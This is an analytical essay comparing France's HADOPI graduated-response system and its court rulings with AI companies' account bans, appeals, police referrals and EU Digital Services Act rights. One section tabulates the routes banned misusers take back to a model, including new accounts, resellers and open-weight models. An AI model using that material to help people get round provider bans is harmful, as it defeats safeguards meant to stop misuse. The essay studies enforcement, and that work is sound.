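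The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require chatbot operators to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". A new regulator could advise companies on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The bill was still in committee in early December. Members were likely to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

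### Other ways to reach a model

Opening a second account is only one way around a ban. The table shows who could block each route and what drawbacks it may still have for the user.

| Route | Who can block it? | What may it cost the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A new account with the same provider | The provider, if it links the two accounts | Time, another payment or an identity check |
| Another provider | The other company, if it detects the misuse or learns of the ban | A less suitable model and a new set of filters |
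| Access bought from a reseller | The provider, if it finds the reseller's accounts | A higher price, and the risk that the reseller reads the prompts |
| A model with open weights | Nobody, once the user has downloaded it | Suitable hardware and some technical skill |

Many of the attackers described in the British cyber agency's November warning used open models or illegal resellers, so a ban by one company would not have stopped them.

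The cost model used *e* for the share of suspended misusers who return. A provider can't measure *e* just by counting the returns it catches, for the same reason that HADOPI's second notices did not reveal how many households had carried on:

share caught returning = *e* × chance of spotting a return

Suppose a provider detects that 5% of the people it bans have returned with a new account. The actual share who returned is 10% if the provider detects half of all returns, and 50% if it detects one in ten. Until February 2026, such a count would have included the Tumbler Ridge user among the people kept out by a ban.

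O'Leary gives no figure for how often banned users return to ChatGPT. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans does not show a return rate either, because it counts accounts rather than people.

A provider could get a better estimate by testing its own detection. After a simulated ban, its staff could open new accounts using misusers' known methods and record how many the system detects. The result would still not count people who moved to another company.

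A French household usually had one internet line that it could not easily replace, though it could change how it copied files, for example by switching to streaming. A banned AI user can open a new account and continue the same misuse. Cutting off a French home might therefore have stopped more of the targeted conduct than banning an AI account does, although courts rarely did this and some deputies expected suspended subscribers to sign up with another provider.

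### What a ban still achieves

A ban can be useful even if many people return, because getting back in takes time. Suppose each account lasts *L* days before the provider bans it, and the misuser needs *S* days to replace it. The share of time the misuser is active is:

*L* / (*L* + *S*)

Faster detection alone achieves little when new accounts are easy to get. If a misuser's account lasts ten days before a ban and a replacement takes an hour, the misuser is active 99.6% of the time. Banning each account after one day lowers this only to 96%. If the provider also makes a replacement take six days, perhaps through an identity check, the figure falls to 14%.

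The price of a new account matters most for misuse that needs a steady supply of answers. A spammer who earns €5 from each account before losing it will probably give up if a new one costs €10. Someone who needs a single answer about a weapon may be willing to pay €10, and can do the harm on the first day back.

A ban may also cut a user off from the most capable models. That hardly matters to someone writing fraudulent messages, but it may greatly hinder an attacker who relies on an agent to find unfamiliar weaknesses in software.

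The records a company keeps about a banned account can help investigators later. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's federal police, with information about the account it had banned the previous June. Such records can also help the company judge a new account. One violent conversation may be a bad joke, but someone who returns after a ban and resumes the same subject gives reviewers more reason for concern. Reviewers can see this pattern only if the company has kept the earlier conversation and linked the accounts.

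However, a company can no longer see what a banned user does after they move to another company. If the user was planning violence, the first company will not see the plan become more specific. Keeping the account open to watch the user would be hard to defend if the model kept helping them, so it may be better to ban the account and tell someone else.

### When the harm happens offline

Some misusers do harm through the account itself. If a provider blocks a spammer's prompts, the spammer at least has to find another way to write the messages. But a person can commit a shooting without the model. A ban may remove advice or encouragement, but only someone offline, such as the police or a mental health service, can take away a gun or visit the person.

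HADOPI could refer a gross negligence case to a prosecutor only after sending two notices and detecting a third infringement. An AI provider that sees a credible threat to someone's life may need to make a referral before sending any warning, whatever it then does with the account.

Providers already make such reports. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not break the figure down. As Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), it also gave no earlier figure for comparison. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be more useful if they also covered how many referrals led police to a real danger and how long each referral took.

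Response times vary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office, and Anthropic reported that conversation too. The company has not published the threshold it applied in either case.

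### The privacy objection to police referral

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect the company to pass these on to the police, some will stop asking for help. A mistaken report can also put someone in danger, for example if armed officers visit a person in a mental health crisis.

Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them reveal a real plan. The company identifies 45 of these, but also wrongly reports one in every 100,000 other users. The police would receive 45 correct reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than one in 100 would be right. For half of them to be right, the company could wrongly report only about one in 11 million other users. With a stricter threshold, it would make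 fewer mistaken reports but miss more of the 50.

Legal penalties could push companies to report too much. According to an opinion column in the Epoch Times, Bill C-34 would give Canadian chatbot operators this incentive through unclear duties and large fines. The concern is reasonable, since a needless report may seriously harm the user but does little harm to the company.

The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) writes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that, under Korean law, a company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. Jeong adds that a company that actively looks for danger may end up with more responsibility than one that never looks. A law that sets a clear threshold for reporting and protects companies that follow it in good faith could reduce the risk of both claims.

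The privacy objection is strongest against routine reporting of violent fantasies, and much weaker when someone names a victim and describes a plan. The Tumbler Ridge problem falls between the two, because reviewers see enough to ban an account but too little to identify an imminent attack. OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts in such cases. It also promised to direct distressed users to local support, which need not involve the police.

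### Should companies share lists of banned users?

If one AI company bans someone for planning violence, the next company sees only a new customer and may respond to their first violation there with a warning. In France, rights holders sent their reports to a single authority, which asked internet providers to identify the subscribers. The authority could therefore, in principle, recognise someone who had changed provider.

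AI companies could copy this by sharing the names or identifying details of people they have banned. In the letter, O'Leary offered to work with other companies on best practices for referrals, but did not promise to tell them whom OpenAI had banned.

A shared list of banned users would spread mistakes as well as warnings. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. If it had immediately passed every ban to its competitors, those people could have lost access to several services because of one company's error. Many other entries would have been irrelevant, because Anthropic also bans people for living in countries it does not serve. A name on such a list could also reveal something sensitive about a person, even if the list included no prompts.

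A narrower arrangement would avoid much of this. Companies could share names only for serious violations that staff have confirmed, remove them after a fixed time and correct mistakes at every company that received them. For fraud or hacking, they could often share technical details instead of names, such as the code an attacker used, so that others could recognise the operation. Reports of child sexual exploitation already go to a central body, NCMEC, and a similar clearing house could receive the most serious cases of other kinds. It would need rules on who may search its records, or they could become a way to investigate ordinary users.

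## Who decides on a cut-off, and how is a mistake put right?

In France, a public authority can warn subscribers, but only a court can cut them off. The authority now also needs independent approval before it takes the third step. An AI provider can close an account without outside approval, and a user who wants a mistake corrected usually has to ask the same company, although EU law gives some users further rights.

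### Why France needed a judge

The first HADOPI bill would have let the authority suspend connections itself. France's Constitutional Council struck out that power in its *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009), applying two articles of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is part of the French constitution.

Article 11 protects the free communication of thoughts and opinions. The Council reasoned that this included access to online services, because people now used the internet to express opinions and take part in democratic life. Parliament could limit this freedom only as far as necessary and proportionate. The bill would have let HADOPI, an administrative body rather than a court, cut off anyone in the country, even at home. The Council held that Parliament could not give an administrative body such a power to protect copyright, whatever safeguards it added.

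Article 9 protects the presumption of innocence. Under the bill, a subscriber whose IP address appeared in a report could escape a penalty by proving that someone else had fraudulently used the line. The Council objected that this reversed the burden of proof. Claire Morel, the subscriber in the earlier example, would have had to work out what had happened on her wifi months earlier, while HADOPI only needed her IP address and a time.

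The Council left the warnings in place. According to IRIS, a legal newsletter, the culture minister responded that HADOPI would now handle only the "preventive and educational aspect", which meant sending the warnings. That autumn, Parliament gave judges the power to suspend access, and in 2013 the government withdrew that power in negligence cases.

### Why the third match is different

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with an earlier stage of the procedure, when the authority identifies the subscriber. In 2021 the Conseil d'État asked the EU court whether HADOPI needed independent approval each time it obtained a name. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* explains that the French court considered such approval nearly unworkable because HADOPI collected so many names each year. The French court also asked whether an automated check would be enough, perhaps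 supervised by a separate unit inside the authority.

On 30 April 2024, in case C-470/21, the European court ruled that the authority can obtain the name behind an IP address without prior approval, even for a minor offence, because the name reveals little by itself. One political documentary suggests little about a household, but three on the same subject begin to suggest a political opinion. The court therefore required approval before the authority links the same person's name to shared works a third time.

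A court or an independent administrative body must give this approval before the match, except in a justified emergency. The body must be separate from the authority that wants the data, and the check can't be fully automated. These two requirements ruled out both shortcuts the French court had suggested.

The objection about volume is much weaker at the third step. Arcom had 3,765 third-step cases in 2024, or about 15 per working day. If each took 20 minutes to review, that would be five hours' work a day. The number of requests might be somewhat higher, since some would not lead to a third letter, but a small office could handle them.

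Arcom may struggle to know when to ask for the independent body's agreement, because it often can't tell that a new IP address belongs to someone it has already warned twice until the access company supplies the name. A separate system could compare names and count earlier notices without showing anyone the titles. An official would see the name and the titles together only after the independent body agreed.

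As the Conseil d'État reads the European judgment, that body would have to refuse a request concerning an ordinary offence if the match would let Arcom draw precise conclusions about someone's private life. It could approve such a match if there were reason to suspect serious crime. Two households that shared the same number of films could therefore be treated differently if one shared comedies and the other shared films that suggested its members' sexuality.

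The Conseil d'État goes further in its English summary, where it says the body should refuse whenever the evidence doesn't point to a serious offence. Taken literally, this would end nearly all negligence cases at the third step, since gross negligence is a minor offence. Under the decision itself, refusal depends on what the match would reveal, so a new decree could probably allow the routine cases to continue.

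### What the Conseil d'État stopped in 2026

Two years to the day after the European judgment, the Conseil d'État found two defects in the French rules. One was the missing approval, and the other concerned how internet access companies store their customers' data.

EU law lets France require internet providers to keep everyone's IP addresses for use against minor offences, but only if the providers store them separately from names and from other records of what customers do online. Otherwise, somebody could combine the records into a profile of a person's life. The providers must use a secure system that can link an address to a name while keeping the records separate, and a public authority other than the one asking for the data must regularly check that this separation works.

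The culture minister argued that France's four main internet providers already stored the data this way. The court did not decide whether that was true, but objected that no French law required the providers to do so for minor offences, and that the decree did not limit Arcom to data stored properly.

The minister also asked for twelve months to introduce new rules. The court refused because a national judge can postpone the effects of a ruling based on EU law only in exceptional cases of overriding need, and the minister had not shown one. The table shows what Arcom can do until the government changes the rules.

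| Step | Can Arcom take it now? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Yes | The access company stored the data separately |
| Second notice, with proof of the date | Yes | Same condition |
| Third match, leading to a letter about prosecution and a possible referral | No | New rules and independent approval |
| Request for a name in a case of serious infringement | Yes | None on storage, but the limit on a third match remains |

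The Conseil d'État ordered the prime minister to repeal the unlawful parts of the decree but set no daily fine for failing to do so. Rees reports that in September, with the decree unchanged, the four associations that had won the case went back to court, which could be expensive for the state. They want the judges to force the government to comply, according to Musset (2026) in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice*. The French press had reported no outcome by early December.

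The court imposed its limits directly on Arcom, which must follow them whether or not the prime minister repeals anything. The government's delay therefore does not restore the third step.

### Which prosecutions are still possible?

La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) says that Arcom "can no longer take you to court". That is right for the usual negligence case. The offence is still in the code, but Arcom, which supplied the cases, can't prepare new ones. If an agent today recorded Claire's address for the third time, Arcom could not connect her name with the film to warn her about prosecution or send her file to a prosecutor.

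Infringement is different because the ruling lets Arcom request a name without checking how the company stored it if the facts may amount to infringement and also fall within serious crime. The decision makes these separate conditions, so sharing one film isn't necessarily enough, even though the English summary gives counterfeiting, its word for infringement, as an example of a serious offence. Théo, who shared a single comedy, would hardly meet the second condition, but the subscriber whom HADOPI referred after more than 1,500 recorded acts of sharing might.

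Arcom could probably still refer such a case if it did not need a third match, because the court annulled only the rules on that match. But the court also said that the access that may continue serves only to send the two warnings, so a defence lawyer could contest the referral.

Rights holders can presumably also complain directly to a prosecutor or sue an infringer, since the decree governs only Arcom's data. They would need another way to identify the person behind the IP address, which is hardly worth the effort for one film. The ruling contains no instructions about files that Arcom had already sent to prosecutors. Defendants in those cases may argue that Arcom obtained their names unlawfully.

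### When the provider is also the judge

An AI provider's power to judge and punish its users comes from the contract they accepted. Public authorities may play no part in the decision. In 2025, no authority in an EU country ordered OpenAI to remove illegal content or hand over information under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

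Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems, enforces the rules and investigates appeals. To appeal, a banned user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more e-mail. Someone who thinks a warning was a mistake has to send an e-mail instead, and members of an organisation on hold can request a review from the account screen.

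The European court would not have accepted this arrangement for the French third step. Arcom is an independent authority, but it can't approve its own request for data. The same reasoning applies to companies, because staff who built a filter may review a case with the same assumptions about what looks suspicious, and may find it awkward to admit that the filter often fails. Anthropic does not promise in its appeal instructions that different people will review the case.

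An internal review is still useful because many mistakes are easy to recognise. Even a reviewer who isn't independent of the company can see that a flagged "attack plan" is a chapter of a novel. The company also has the full conversation, which an outside judge would have to obtain. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict this depending on the violation, so a banned novelist may be able to recover the chapter.

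Correcting a mistake also has to include restoring what the user lost. OpenAI made the people it wrongly removed from its cybersecurity programme apply again instead of restoring their access. A French court that overturned a suspension would be very unlikely to make the subscriber apply for a new internet contract.

### How many bans are mistaken?

Going by the totals in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company reversed 42,000 bans between January and June 2026. That is about 10.6% of the 398,000 appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but neither percentage is an error rate.

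The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. Someone who lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who lost one of 500 fake accounts may not bother. But a fraudster also loses nothing by filling in a form. So the figure could be too high or too low as a guide to all bans.

In the 0.4% figure, a ban counts as correct if nobody appealed or if the company rejected the appeal. But a wrongly banned user may not know about the appeal form, may expect no reply, or may open an account with a competitor instead. The company may also repeat its mistake when it reviews an appeal.

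Anthropic might reverse a ban because it was a mistake, or to give a real offender another chance. Some appeals from June were probably still undecided at the end of the period, and some decided in January may have concerned bans from December.

Suppose every reversal did correct a mistake, and ignore the delays. Call *W* the number of wrongful bans, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *c* the share of those appeals that succeed. Then:

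42,000 = *W* × *a* × *c*

Only the number on the left is public. The table shows what it would mean under different assumptions.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal (*a*) | Their appeals that succeed (*c*) | Wrongful bans (*W*) | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

The same published total could therefore hide a twentyfold difference.

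A random audit would estimate the rate of mistaken bans better than appeals do, because it doesn't depend on who chooses to appeal. If outside reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 2%, with a likely range of 1% to 3%. The reviewers should sample each kind of violation separately, because a sample full of automatically created accounts would reveal little about mistaken bans of novelists or security researchers.

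France has to accept something similar. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-470/21, La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) requires an independent body to regularly check the authority's system for safeguards against abuse and for its "effectiveness and reliability in detecting potential offending conduct". Such checks would be at least as useful for a company that closes accounts on Anthropic's scale as for a public authority that sends e-mails about films.

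### What EU law gives the user

The Digital Services Act is a 2022 EU regulation on companies that carry or store other people's information online. Four of its articles cover the stages of a dispute about a suspended account.

| Article | What the company must do | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give clear and specific reasons for a restriction, including the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest it | Hosting services, which store information for users |
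| 20 | Accept free electronic complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | Online platforms |
| 21 | Cooperate in good faith with a certified outside dispute body that the user chooses | Online platforms |
| 23 | Suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning | Online platforms |

Article 23 comes closest to a graduated response. It requires both a warning and a suspension, so a platform can't just keep warning the same person. When deciding on a suspension, the platform has to consider how much illegal content the person provided, what share of their activity it was, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. HADOPI counted three sightings without considering any of these factors.

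But Article 23 does not give every user a right to a warning. It covers illegal content, while most AI services' rules also forbid some legal content, such as explicit fiction. The regulation also lets platforms set stricter measures for manifestly illegal content linked to serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. OpenAI's immediate bans for uploading such material are compatible with that.

Article 17 has gaps as well. It applies when a company acts because of information the user provided. If Anthropic bans someone for opening an account in an unsupported country, the article may not apply, because the ban isn't based on the user's prompts. The company also owes an explanation only if it has the user's contact details, and it owes none to senders of deceptive bulk advertising.

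The outside dispute body under Article 21 charges users little or nothing, and if it finds for the user, the platform pays the fees. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind either side, and the user can still go to court. The body is independent, but a freelancer who loses €100 of work a day would lose €9,000 in 90 days, and the company could then ignore the decision.

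### Which AI services does it cover?

The act distinguishes between storing information and spreading it to the public, and an online platform does both at the user's request. A public catalogue of user-built chatbots fits that description well, but a private conversation fits it badly because normally only the user and the provider can see it.

OpenAI's report for 2025 covered ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the first version of its video generator Sora. OpenAI told users they may challenge certain decisions through a complaints system under Article 20. The report did not cover its API, so a homework company that loses its API key may have only its contract to rely on, even though hundreds of pupils might also lose the service.

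Anthropic takes a narrower view, reporting that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act, but its overview does not name them. They probably include features for publishing or sharing material. A user banned for a private prompt might therefore have clearer rights at one company than at the other, even if the prompt was the same. A court could disagree with either company's reading of the act.

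The act adds duties such as risk assessments and outside audits for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that its online services had well below that number in the six months to October 2025. Below the threshold, Articles 20, 21 and 23 still apply to a platform unless it is a small business, and Article 17 applies to hosting services of any size.

The act also produces data, but in forms designed for social media. OpenAI counts its warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. If it removes a file and closes the account that uploaded it, this appears in the tables as two actions. These choices follow from the standard template, but they mean the total cannot be used to compare users who were warned with users who were cut off.

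### Is losing an AI account serious enough for a judge?

The case against French-style protection is that a banned user loses only one product. The Constitutional Council was worried about people who could no longer read the news, write to a friend or take part in politics from home. Someone banned from Claude can still do all of that, and can switch to ChatGPT immediately. The rest of the household keeps its internet connection. Closing the account also carries no fine or criminal record.

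Constitutional rights also mainly restrict the state. The Council considered what Parliament could allow a public authority to do to the whole population. A provider is deciding whom it will serve, and it no more needs a judge for that than a café owner does to refuse a customer who threatens the staff.

These arguments are good for someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners, but weaker for a firm that has built its product on one model. Its programmers may have spent months adapting prompts and testing answers, and another model may behave differently. If the firm had to accept a contract written by the provider in order to do its work, that contract is a weak reason to let the provider make all the decisions.

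Competition helps less if companies copy one another's bans. With a shared list like the one in the previous section, losing an account with one provider would be much more like losing a home's only internet line, and the case for outside review would be stronger.

The best argument against requiring a judge for every ban is the number of bans. Reviewing 63,000 bans a day at five minutes each would take 5,250 hours, or more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Most of that time would probably be spent on fake accounts whose owners don't want a hearing.

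Prior review would also be dangerous in urgent cases. The espionage group described earlier could go from finding a weakness to stealing a database within hours, so a judge who approved the cut-off on the next working day would be too late. The European court allowed the authority to act before review in a justified emergency, even though its case concerned only copied films.

### Blocking first and reviewing afterwards

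A provider could act quickly and still allow independent review by making the first cut-off temporary. It would block the dangerous activity at once, give the user a reason and a way to reply, and have an employee check the case within a day. If the provider then wanted a permanent ban and the user objected, an outside reviewer would decide.

A quick review makes an immediate block easier to justify, because much of the harm to an innocent user comes from waiting to regain access. In the earlier cost model, the threshold for warning first was 0.74*E* with fairly reliable flags, where *E* is what a suspension costs an innocent user. If that user loses €100 a day and an appeal takes two weeks, *E* is €1,400 and the threshold is about €1,040. If the review takes one day, the threshold falls to €74. The provider can then block at once in many cases where it would otherwise have to warn first.

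The outside reviewer would see only contested cases. If users asked for outside review of all 356,000 appeals that did not lead to a reversal, at 20 minutes each, the work would take about 119,000 hours in six months and require roughly 150 full-time reviewers. A small deposit, returned to anyone who wins, would discourage a spammer from contesting hundreds of bans, though the reviewer should waive it for people who can't pay.

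If the reviewer misses the deadline, a block for a minor violation should lapse, because otherwise neglect can turn a temporary measure into a ban. For a suspected biological weapon, restoring full access because the review was late would be reckless, so a sensible rule would keep the dangerous subject blocked and restore everything else.

The reviewer would also have to read private conversations, which creates the problem that worried the European court. Users who object to a ban could choose whether to release the flagged conversation, and the company could remove unrelated chats first. Even so, someone banned over questions about a failing marriage may prefer losing the account to letting a reviewer read them.

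Giving reasons also carries a risk, because an attacker can learn from them. The company could tell the user which conversation broke which rule without revealing how the classifier recognised it, and show the technical evidence only to the reviewer. The user would then see only part of the case, whereas the accused in a trial sees all of it. This is a reasonable compromise if the user may get the account back within days, but a poor one if the company also gives the user's name to the police.
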